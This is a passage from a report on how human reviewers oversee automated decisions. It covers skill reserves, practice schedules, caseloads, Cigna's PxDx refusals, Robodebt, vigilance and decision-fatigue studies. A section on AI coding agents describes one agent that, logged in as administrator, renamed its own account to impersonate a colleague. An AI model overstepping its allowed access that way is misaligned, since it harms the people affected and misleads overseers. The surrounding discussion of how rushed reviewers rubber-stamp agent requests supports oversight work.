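An office can accept an occasional bad week if it wants the lowest total cost, but not if it has promised to catch at least half the errors at all times. Gan and Gan calculate that keeping this promise would add about 15% to the organisation's costs with the strong checker and nothing with the other two.

When the checker fails, reviewers can make up some of the loss by objecting more readily. If the office with the strong checker accepts a false alarm rate of 20%, its detection rate at the first failure rises from 21.5% to 50.6%. With 960 correct proposals a day, its reviewers would then raise about 192 false alarms instead of 48.

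The model assumes that skill and the checker can substitute for each other. If skilled reviewers benefit more from the checker than unskilled ones, a better checker could make skill more valuable. The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed. If a change in the benefit rules made its scores unreliable without anyone noticing, reviewers would keep trusting them. To test the prediction, Gan and Gan suggest introducing a checking tool to different teams in random order and regularly testing all the teams without it. Such a study could separate the tool's effect from the effects of changes in cases or workload, which the Polish study could not do.

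### How much skill to hold in reserve

Retraining reviewers only after the checker fails will not help with the cases already waiting. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill the office needs beforehand. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1, a tenth of the skill fades each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure. Existing skill then has to last for the period of the failure and the next three.

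If the office starts with exactly the required skill level of 1 and loses a tenth of its skill three times, its level falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, so it meets the requirement only at the start. To have 1 left after the three losses, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.729, or about 1.372, which is 37% more than the requirement.

In the illustration's units, reviewers need a skill level of 2.46 to catch half the errors without the checker. Multiplying that by 1.372 gives about 3.37, the level at which they catch about 60%. An office that must never fall below 50% therefore needs reviewers who can catch about 60% on the day the checker fails. A lower starting rate is enough if some trainees are about to qualify, or if working without the checker keeps people in practice.

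Nobody has measured how quickly benefit reviewers lose skill. An office could estimate the rate by testing the same reviewers without the tool every few months, but it would have to combine results from many reviewers because the error in one person's score could hide a small loss. Gan and Gan calculate that even a test with 100 wrong and 100 right cases measures sensitivity with a standard error of about 0.25.

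### From practice rules to a schedule

Some regulators require recent practice. To keep an active licence, a US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Gan and Gan report that an operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. All operators also take a test and practise certain emergencies every year. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

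Regular work does not maintain every skill. The pilots in the simulator were all flying for US airlines, so they had presumably met the rule on landings, yet nearly all made errors when they navigated without the computer. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, but government auditors found in 2016 that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so. A rule for reviewers should therefore name the skills they must practise without the system, and someone must record how often they practise them.

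Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules to reviewers, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervision for anyone returning after too little practice. In the benefit office, the schedule might look like this:

| When | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Every week | Decides ten claims from the file alone, before seeing the system's proposal or the checker's score |
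| Every quarter | Completes at least 100 of these claims |
| Twice a year | Takes a test, without the system or the checker, on files with known answers |
| After missing the quarterly minimum | Decides 40 claims under supervision before reviewing alone again |
| When a rule changes | Works out the first 20 claims under the new rule by hand |

Ten claims a week come to 130 a quarter, which leaves room for holidays. No study shows how many cases a caseworker needs to stay in practice, so these figures are only a starting point. The office can try fewer claims if test scores hold steady, and should add more or change the mix if scores fall.

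Most claims are easy, so ten chosen at random might include none involving back pay. The office should therefore deliberately include some claims of the kinds the system often gets wrong, and vary them. In the simulator study, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when instruments failed, possibly because airlines train for only a few familiar failures.

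Before any of these decisions takes effect, the office compares it with the system's proposal, and a colleague settles any disagreement. This protects the claimant if a reviewer who is out of practice makes a mistake, and the reviewer learns of the mistake while they still remember the case.

### What practice costs, and which skills to let go

Suppose it takes 12 minutes to decide a claim from the file alone and 2.4 minutes to review a proposal. Deciding ten claims a week this way then takes each reviewer an extra 96 minutes. For eight reviewers that is 12.8 hours a week, enough time to review 320 of the office's 5,000 weekly proposals. The office can hire someone for those hours or reduce the time for each remaining proposal to about 2.24 minutes. The tests and supervised returns take additional time.

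The World Economic Forum's July 2026 article *The oversight paradox* argues that institutions should require this kind of practice rather than leave it to individuals. Reviewers with a daily quota are indeed unlikely to volunteer for slower work. But the article treats the loss of skill as established, while the results of the colonoscopy studies conflict on whether it happens. An office could reasonably start with the tests and a little practice, then add more practice if unaided scores fall.

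There is also a good argument for letting some skills lapse. Few offices make their accountants practise long division in case the calculators fail. When a system does a task better and more cheaply than people, the hours spent keeping up the old skill could go to something more useful. Gan and Gan accept that an office may need little or no human reserve if it has a second checker, can bring in outside experts quickly, or can safely wait. Unlike a pilot in mid-air, a benefit office can often hold its decisions for a day, but not for a month if claimants need the money for rent.

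The comparison with calculators fails when people need the skill to notice that the system is wrong. A reviewer who no longer knows how to spread back pay over several months will miss the system's mistakes in doing so, even on days when every system is running. The office can use its list of errors to decide which skills to keep. If recognising an error takes a certain skill and no other check would catch it, reviewers need to practise that skill. They can probably stop practising how to lay out a decision letter, because the system does this and the layout doesn't affect whether the decision is right.

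## Setting caseloads and targets

Practice claims and tests use hours that the benefit office also needs for its daily caseload. Its managers gave reviewers 2.4 minutes for each proposal by dividing the available minutes by the number of proposals. Anyone setting a caseload should start with how long it takes to find an error, which the managers did not consider.

### How long a careful check takes

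The time a review takes depends on what the reviewer has to decide. As the EDPS points out, a reviewer may need less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows a driving offence. In the benefit office, comparing the system's figure with a payslip might take a minute. Spreading back pay over the right months takes longer, because the reviewer has to find the earlier payslips and apply the rule.

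The office can run a trial to measure how long reviews take. It picks about 100 recent files at random and mixes in some seeded cases (files with known answers). Several reviewers check them with no quota and record all the time each file takes, including time spent on telephone calls and on writing the reasons for an override. They then check a similar set at 2.4 minutes a file. The difference between the two detection rates shows what the extra time achieves. If the difference is small, the office can keep the faster pace.

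Managers should base caseloads on the average time per file, which can be much longer than a typical file takes. Suppose that 80% of files take six minutes, 15% take 24 minutes and 5% take 72 minutes. The average is 12 minutes, because the slowest fifth of the files take up 60% of the time. If a team can finish 200 files a day at that average, a manager who planned on six minutes per file would expect 400. Reviewers would then have to hurry through the long files, which often take long because their documents contradict each other.

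### What 2,400 minutes can cover

The eight reviewers have a total of 2,400 minutes a day, so they can spend 2.4 minutes on each of the 1,000 proposals or 12 minutes on each of 200. Suppose the trial shows that they do worse at the faster pace than the first calculation for this office assumed, and that a fast check catches only 25% of the day's 40 wrong decisions. A careful check catches 70% of the wrong decisions in the cases it covers.

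| What reviewers do | Wrong decisions in the cases they read | Caught | Read but missed | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check of all 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Careful check of a random 200 | 8 | about 6 | about 2 | 32 |
| Careful check of the 200 riskiest cases, if these contain half the errors | 20 | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Careful check of all 50 back-pay cases and a random 150 of the rest | about 23 | about 16 | about 7 | about 17 |

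The last row uses the earlier supposition that the day's 50 back-pay cases contain 20 of the 40 errors.

Fast review catches more errors than careful review of 200 randomly chosen cases, because those 200 contain only about eight errors. But fast review leaves 30 wrong decisions with a reviewer's approval. An official who later hears an appeal may take that approval to mean that somebody checked the case properly.

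Fast reviewers also tend to catch the same kinds of error every day. In two minutes they might spot a wrong date, but they would probably miss miscounted back pay. A random sample of 200 cases would include about ten back-pay cases, four of them wrong, and careful reviewers would probably find about three on the first day. If the developer then corrects the rule, the system makes 20 fewer errors every day. A careful sample can therefore prevent more errors than it catches, as long as someone tells the developer what the reviewers find.

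Careful review also produces fewer false alarms. If reviewers wrongly object to 5% of correct decisions at either pace, fast review produces 48 false alarms and ten catches a day, while careful review of the 200 riskiest cases produces nine false alarms and 14 catches.

The office would need 40 reviewers to check all 1,000 cases carefully, and they would catch 28 errors. The first eight reviewers, working on the riskiest cases, spend just under three hours for each error they catch. The other 32 would spend more than 11 hours for each additional error. That extra time could be justified when an error costs a family its rent, but hardly when it changes a payment by a small amount.

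### Choosing which cases to read

A careful check of 200 cases catches more errors than a fast check of everything only if the 200 contain more than 14 of the 40 errors, or about 36%. A random 200 would contain 20% of the errors, so the ranking has to do nearly twice as well as chance. The office can test a ranking on past decisions, but most of the errors it knows about come from appeals and earlier overrides. A ranking built on those errors will favour the kinds that people already find.

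The ranking should also account for harm. A decision with a 40% chance of being wrong by 20 has an expected error of 8, while one with a 10% chance of wrongly refusing someone 600 has an expected error of 60. The reviewer should check the second one first, even though it is more likely to be right.

If the system often merges the records of claimants with very common surnames, and the ranking doesn't account for this, their cases may rank low and go out unread every day. The 150 cases chosen at random each day, shown in the last row of the table, protect against this. Over 20 working days they come to 3,000 cases with about 63 errors, of which reviewers would catch about 44. Dividing 44 by the 70% detection rate gives an estimate of 63 errors, or 2.1% of those cases. The office can then estimate that about 17 of the 800 decisions it leaves unread each day are wrong, which it could not do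 without the random cases.

A randomised trial in Sweden tested this way of directing scarce reading time in breast screening, with about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram. In the AI group, a system scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. If about a tenth of examinations get the top score, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. The trial's interim results showed a 44% reduction in reading workload.

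Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas, so detection may have improved partly because of the marks and not because of how the system divided up the reading. At least one radiologist in the Swedish programme still read every mammogram, a safeguard the benefit office lacks. The trial supports giving risky cases more attention, but it is weaker evidence for leaving the other 800 unread.

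### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The best-known example of very short review comes from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a Cigna process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). Cigna keeps a list of the illnesses for which it considers each test or treatment acceptable. When a claim doesn't match the list, the system marks it for refusal and a doctor employed by Cigna as a medical director signs the refusal. Former employees said the directors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

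Company documents showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At one minute per claim, the work would have taken 5,000 hours. One director refused 121,000 claims in the two months. Each director received a monthly scorecard showing how many claims they had cleared.

The short times do not show how many refusals were wrong. A mismatch between a test and a diagnosis code can be a sound reason to refuse payment, and a computer can find one on its own. But a doctor who never opens the file cannot notice when the list doesn't suit the patient. One refusal was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in a man with bone pain. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test,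 an independent reviewer who read his medical record found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

The money at stake helps explain the process. Former executives told ProPublica that refusing a claim after the usual review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars. For small claims, it had been cheaper to pay without looking. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. At that price, a careful check costs more than it can save, so most claims will go unread whatever the insurer does. The insurer still chooses whether to pay or refuse unread claims, and so who pays for the errors. Appeals would correct few of these errors, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

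Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that PxDx exists to speed up payment for routine screenings and that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. In a lawsuit that patients brought in California, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). In its answer to the complaint, it also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025).

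The patients' insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement because doctors used it. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument. The judge held that letting an algorithm decide as long as a director "pushes the button" conflicts with the plain language of the plans. The patients could therefore pursue their claim that Cigna had breached its duties to them. The judge dismissed their claims for wrongly refused benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

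At that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct, if it happened, would break the law, so the ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August, Cigna and the two remaining named patients asked for about two more weeks to question the company's last corporate witness. They also proposed 29 October as the deadline for the patients' request to represent a wider class. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

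### How targets change decisions

A quota can discourage overrides even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a benefit reviewer has 300 minutes for 25 cases, or 12 minutes each. Confirming a proposal takes 10 minutes, and overriding one takes 30 because the reviewer has to telephone the employer and write down reasons. The 25 cases take 290 minutes with two overrides and 310 with three. A reviewer who suspects a third error late in the afternoon therefore has a reason to let it pass, because overriding it would mean missing the quota.

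US patent examiners face a similar imbalance, since rejecting an application means finding earlier inventions and explaining why they matter. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through promotions that cut their time per application. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were below average in quality. Promotions also change an examiner's experience and authority, so the reduced time may not be the only cause. The examiners also judged people's applications, not a computer's proposals. But the study followed people in their real jobs, where bad decisions had consequences, and few experiments on review can do that.

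Other targets push reviewers towards one result. Between 2016 and 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. It compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency, Centrelink, with their tax records, and a mismatch often led to a debt notice. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because internal policies and performance targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

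Accounts differ on how far those targets applied to individual staff. In the Canberra Times' *Centrelink robo debt public servants removed for asking too many questions*, a Centrelink spokesman denied that staff had to raise six to ten debt notices a day and said the agency had only its usual service standards for dealing with debts quickly. In YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme*, he also denied that staff on income reviews had weekly targets. A Senate inquiry included the effect of staff performance targets in its *Terms of Reference*, published by the Parliament of Australia.

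There is firmer evidence of pressure at senior levels. Karen Harfield, who had managed customer compliance at the responsible department, told a royal commission that senior staff resisted overhauling the robodebt scheme. *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (The New Daily, 2022) reports that the government's budget required more interventions. Careful review looks like lost revenue when a budget already counts on money from unverified debts.

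More time for each case would not have been enough to fix Robodebt. The scheme relied on income averaging, which spreads a year's earnings evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits while out of work would appear to have earned 1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no pay. A reviewer with time to ask for payslips could have seen the mistake in one person's debt, but only senior officials could have abandoned the method. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the royal commission's finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

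Managers can also suppress overrides without setting any number. In the Polish job centres, managers sometimes forbade overrides, and the EDPS reports that they were afraid of scrutiny from higher authorities. The advisers also had excessive workloads. The algorithm they supervised placed each job seeker in one of three groups, which determined how much help the person received, and it displayed its results in a way that made them hard to check against the person's circumstances. An adviser in such an office has little reason to spend an extra 15 minutes checking whether a classification is wrong.

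Reviewers may favour their employer even without such pressure. The EDPS describes a 2025 study in which the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals. Some decided alone, while others saw recommendations from one of two versions of an AI system, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether or not anyone had stated those interests.

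The professionals may have been unable to tell which recommendations were fair, and more time or information could have helped them. Either would do less for a reviewer who sees the unfairness and thinks the employer prefers it. That reviewer will look to the monthly scorecard to see what the employer wants, and if it lists only cases closed, a written policy on fairness will probably have little effect.

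### What to count instead

The benefit office could set the caseload at an average of 25 careful checks a day for each reviewer, measured over a week or longer so that one difficult file does not force the reviewer to rush the next. It should not set a minimum or maximum number of overrides, because a minimum would lead reviewers to object to correct decisions and a maximum would make them approve wrong ones. The office can still monitor how often each reviewer overrides decisions. A reviewer who hasn't overridden anything for a month may be approving cases without reading them, or may have had easy cases. Detection and false alarm rates on seeded cases can help the office tell which.

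Managers also need to decide beforehand what happens when volume grows. If the system starts proposing 1,500 decisions a day, the same eight reviewers can keep checking every case by cutting the time per case to 1.6 minutes. The office will still report that it checks 100% of decisions, and nobody will see that the checks have become worse. If the office keeps to 12 minutes per case instead, the share of cases that reviewers read falls from 20% to about 13%. That loss is visible, so someone has to accept it, hire more reviewers or slow the system down.

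### AI-written code and requests from AI agents

Software teams face the same problem when their code is written by AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Suppose five engineers each spend two hours a day on review, and a careful review of one change takes 30 minutes. They can carefully review 20 changes a day. If the agents submit 60 a day, the engineers can either spend ten minutes on each change or leave 40 unread.

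A software team has more control over how much it has to review than a benefit office, which can't tell people to stop claiming. The team can limit its agents to as many changes as its engineers can read. It can also rank changes by the damage they could do, so that an engineer reads every change to payments or passwords, while only automated tests check changes to menu wording. Tests check only what somebody thought to test, though, so engineers should still read a random sample of the changes that would otherwise only be tested.

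Agents also ask for permission while they work, for example to run a command or send a message. An engineer who supervises five agents, each of which asks 40 times a day, has 200 requests to answer. At three minutes each, careful answers would take ten hours. The engineer will approve most requests at a glance unless the team reduces their number. The team could let the agents read files and run tests in an isolated copy of the system without asking, and require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. If that leaves 20 requests, the engineer can check them all carefully in an hour.

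Fewer requests would also leave engineers time to look at more than the single action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, or about step nine of 50, and the visible failure came much later. An engineer who examines only the final result, or a request at step 40, sees work that already depends on the mistake.

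One agent was told to ask a colleague called Alex Turner, through the company's chat, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. A request to save a change to a user profile might look harmless, and an engineer would need to see the original task beside it to realise that the task didn't require renaming anyone.

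In 72% of the failed runs, the record already contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. This suggests that reviewers could catch many failures if somebody showed them the evidence. However, the study looked only at failed runs. Successful runs may contain as many apparent contradictions, in which case reviewers who followed up each one would raise many false alarms. The study also relied on an AI model for the tracing, and fewer than half of the model's records had high confidence ratings.

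A team that approves work quickly can't always undo what goes wrong. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Undoing the agent's own work also leaves its effects elsewhere in place, such as the renamed account, and with some current software a restored agent can repeat a payment it has already made. Engineers with an hour a day for each project therefore have good reason to spend part of it on the agent's plan before the agent starts.

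## Arranging hours, breaks, order and deadlines

A caseload of 25 careful checks a day leaves open when the reviewer should do them and how often to take breaks. The oldest research on this, which studied people watching for rare signals, supports short sessions. Studies of people at work support them less strongly.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British radar operators in aircraft were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally moved two steps instead of one. Their detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. Mackworth recommended that people doing such work change over every 30 minutes.

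Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review what reduced the decline in detection. A telephone call, a half-hour break or telling observers how well they were doing could restore detection, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment, detection fell much less when people had a 30-second interruption every five minutes.

### What changes during a long watch

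Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about what causes the fall in detection over time. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers raise their threshold for reporting a signal, so they report fewer signals but also make fewer false alarms. In the same year Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor concluded that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other events, falls. Raja Parasuraman argued in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 review of 42 studies found that sensitivity also fell in many other conditions.

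Some of those losses may be measurement errors, because observers in these experiments make very few false alarms. Suppose an observer's sensitivity stays at 4 while the threshold, measured from the mean of the non-signal distribution, rises from 3 to 3.5. The detection rate falls from 84% to 69%. The false alarm rate also falls, from 0.13% to 0.02%, but in a block of 100 non-signals the researcher will probably see no false alarms either time. Since only the detection rate appears to have changed, the standard formula gives a lower sensitivity even though the observer's sensitivity stayed the same.

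Thomson, Besner and Smilek made this argument in 2016 and tested it by having people watch for the names of four-legged animals. Some of the other words named animals without four legs, and people gave more false alarms to these. When the researchers compared responses to these words with responses to the targets, they found that people's threshold for responding had risen but their sensitivity had not fallen. Klein and Feltmate accept that such errors occur, but think that dismissing every loss of sensitivity goes too far.

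Observers may also stop paying attention altogether. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley assume that on each trial a person either pays attention and compares the evidence with a threshold, or does not pay attention and guesses. Suppose a benefit reviewer, when paying attention, catches 84% of wrong decisions and objects to 16% of right ones. If the reviewer stops paying attention on a fifth of the cases and approves them all, the two rates fall to 67% and 13%. The standard formulas would then show sensitivity falling from 2 to 1.6 and the threshold rising from 0 to 0.35, although neither has changed on the cases the reviewer paid attention to.

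Researchers can separate these causes by varying how obvious the signals are. Someone with a high threshold misses mainly faint signals, while someone who isn't paying attention misses obvious ones too. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* used this method with 99 young adults and found evidence of higher thresholds, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* tested 356 people at a fast pace meant to bring out any loss of sensitivity. Thresholds rose and lapses became more frequent, but the evidence was decisively against a loss of sensitivity.

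That result is evidence against the most popular explanation, that watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) also criticises this explanation as qualitative and vague at best.

The remedy depends on why a reviewer is letting errors through. A break may help if the reviewer's attention has drifted, but a reviewer who has become reluctant to object may need evidence that the system still makes mistakes.

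### Which review jobs resemble the clock

In the clock task, the signal lasts only a moment, the machine sets the pace and the observer cannot go back. Conditions are much the same for someone watching live video from driverless vehicles, or for an engineer who has 30 seconds to veto an AI agent's action. According to *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, detection falls more steeply when events come fast, when people have to hold a lot in memory and when the signals are hard to see.

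A benefit file stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, so a reviewer who loses concentration can reread a payslip. Reviewers also check figures rather than watch a clock. In a task closer to theirs, Gyles and colleagues gave people a second and a half, less time than any caseworker has, to judge whether the average of four three-digit numbers was high enough to count as a signal. Lapses of attention became more frequent during the session, but people also estimated the averages more precisely, and their detection rate changed little.

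An office can unintentionally make file review more like the clock task. If its software moved to the next proposal after 2.4 minutes, a reviewer who lost concentration could miss the evidence and be unable to go back to it.

### Limits for airport screeners

European rules require airport baggage screeners to take a break from examining X-ray images every 20 to 30 minutes, according to Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. NHS guidance for cervical screening calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes. The research behind such limits comes mostly from laboratories. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, and only four of them tested people doing their real jobs.

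One of the four involved 22 baggage screeners at an international airport. Some worked for the usual 20 minutes, while others could stop whenever they chose, up to 60 minutes. The researchers measured detection with simulated weapons that software added to the X-ray images, as airports do routinely. The two groups detected similar shares of these weapons, and the screeners who chose when to stop reported being more engaged. But detection fell over time when bags came through at a high rate.

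With so few screeners, the study could have missed a modest difference between the groups. The study gives some reason to let screeners choose their breaks when the airport is quiet, but not to drop the limit at busy times.

### Changing the order of mammograms

The largest test of case order took place in British breast screening, where two readers normally examine each batch of mammograms in the same order. If their attention fades during a batch, both will be least attentive to the same women's mammograms. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned batches to be read by the two readers in the same order or in opposite orders. The trial covered 1,194,147 women at 46 centres, with 360 readers and a typical batch of 35 women.

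| Result | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Women on whom the two readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers had designed the trial to detect an increase of five cancers found per 10,000 women, and the results are compatible with an increase of at most about four.

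The new order could not help much because readers' detection did not decline during a batch. Readers did recall fewer women as the batch went on, from 6.4% in first position to 4.6% in fortieth. However, 40 examinations take only 20 to 30 minutes, so the batches may have been too short to show a decline in detection.

Because readers often work through several batches in a row, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could examine longer sessions in their 2024 study, of up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. A session of 200 takes about two hours at the median pace of 36 seconds per woman. Detection did not change significantly. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% for the 200th woman, and the average time per woman fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. After a break, readers were slower again and recalled more women.

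Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that readers raise their threshold for recall as they work. British readers may start with such a low threshold that the women they stop recalling have only minimal signs of cancer. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, however, false recalls fell by 10 per 1,000 women over the first 100 cases, but cancers detected also fell, by 0.2 per 1,000. A higher threshold may therefore be harmless in one programme and reduce detections in another. A benefit office whose reviewers already object too seldom should not welcome a further rise in the threshold just because it reduces false alarms.

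Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers work without interruption for as long as they choose. The evidence supports this better than it supports compulsory two-hour sessions. Readers in the study could stop when they felt tired, so nobody knows how well they would have done if made to continue.

The readers' changing threshold also affects the people whose cases they judge. If a benefit office always sorts claims by surname, claimants near the end of the alphabet may regularly get a reviewer who is less willing to object. A random order would stop the same people from always coming last, though it would not make the reviewer more accurate.

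### Parole decisions before lunch

The best-known evidence that tiredness changes decisions comes from Israeli parole hearings. Shai Danziger and colleagues reported in 2011 that prisoners had a better chance of parole early in the day. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* recounts that the chances recovered after a lunch break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, and that tired judges fall back on the easy option of keeping the prisoner in prison. Researchers call this decision fatigue.

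The argument holds only if the cases before and after a break are similar. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that prisoners without lawyers tended to be heard last before a break and were less likely to get parole anyway.

Andreas Glöckner used simulations to show that ordinary time management could produce some of the pattern. Suppose that granting parole takes ten minutes and refusing it takes five, and that a judge can roughly predict the outcome from the file. With seven minutes left before lunch, the judge will start only a case that looks short. The last decision before lunch will then usually be a refusal, even if the judge is no stricter than earlier in the morning.

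These objections show that the original estimate of the effect is probably too large, but not that the effect is zero. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) mentions an unpublished replication that found a weaker effect, and later studies of judges with conflicting results.

### Nurses at the end of a shift

Andersson and colleagues looked for decision fatigue in a Swedish telephone service where nurses rate how urgently callers need care. They explored an earlier set of records, then fixed their hypotheses and tests before obtaining new records of 231,076 calls. This prevented them from choosing whichever comparison happened to support their theory.

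The study's best comparison used afternoons when two shifts of nurses overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had been working for an average of 6.5 hours, and those on the afternoon shift for an average of 0.6 hours. Both groups took calls from the same queue in nearly random order. If making decisions tired the nurses, those near the end of their shift should have chosen the safer, higher urgency ratings more often and relied more on the rating they usually gave to that type of call.

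Neither happened to any important extent in the 9,648 calls eligible for this comparison. Nurses near the end of their shift rated calls only 0.07 points higher on average on a five-point scale. A second comparison, of 3,794 calls before and after breaks, also gave no support for decision fatigue. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if tiredness had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

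The records also show that nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 19.3% at around six in the evening. People probably call about different problems in the evening, when other clinics are closed, but the researchers could easily have mistaken the difference for decision fatigue. Many earlier studies relied on the time of day as evidence of decision fatigue.

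The study measured whether ratings changed, but not whether they were correct or how tired the nurses felt. A computer system also guided the nurses' questions, which may have kept their decisions steady.

Other studies still suggest the opposite. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts became less accurate when they issued many forecasts in a day. However, analysts can often choose the order of their forecasts and may leave the difficult ones until last.

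An office therefore has no good reason to assume that a decision at four o'clock is worse than one at nine. It can find out by comparing reviewers at different stages of their shifts on similar cases at the same hour. Lack of sleep is a separate problem with stronger evidence. Klein and Feltmate report that losing even part of a night's sleep noticeably affects reaction times, so an office should be more careful with night shifts than with ordinary afternoons.

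### Deadlines and the previous case

Frakes and Wasserman found that patent examiners completed many of their first reports just before a deadline, and that these rushed reports needed more revision later. The economists Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li found a similar pattern among drug regulators, who approved more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays. Drugs approved at those times were later associated with more safety problems.

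These findings fit the idea that people check less carefully when they are rushing to finish their outstanding cases. But people may also put off difficult cases, which would go wrong more often even without the rush. In either case, an office should avoid making many difficult cases due on the same day.

One decision can also influence the next. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue (2016) found that US asylum judges were more likely to refuse an applicant if they had granted asylum to the previous one. The economists attribute this to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar results makes the opposite result more likely. A judge who has granted several applications in a row may feel that a refusal is due, even though the cases are unrelated.

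The same mistake could do more harm in the review of automated decisions, because one faulty rule can produce many errors in a row. A benefit reviewer who has just overturned three refusals might hesitate to overturn a fourth, even though the first three are a reason to suspect that the fourth is also wrong. The office should tell reviewers that a system's errors can come in runs, and should not show them a running count of their overrides.

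### A sample week

The reviewer in this example works in the benefit office and has five hours a day for review, divided into one-hour blocks. A careful check takes 12 minutes on average, so each block fits about five files. The blocks start at 9:00, 10:10, 12:45, 13:55 and 15:15. The rest of the day is for lunch, breaks and other work, such as reporting faults to the system's developer.

| Day | Review blocks | Other work |
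|---|---|---|
| Monday | Five blocks of proposals | Letters and fault reports |
| Tuesday | One block of claims decided without the system, then four of proposals | Helping a trainee |
| Wednesday | Five blocks of proposals | 50 minutes discussing disputed cases with colleagues |
| Thursday | One block of claims decided without the system, then four of proposals | Letters and fault reports |
| Friday | Four blocks of proposals, then one left free for files that took too long | Planning the next week's files |

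The reviewer checks about 110 proposals and decides ten practice claims. Filling the free hour on Friday would allow five more files, so leaving it free reduces the reviewer's capacity by about 4%.

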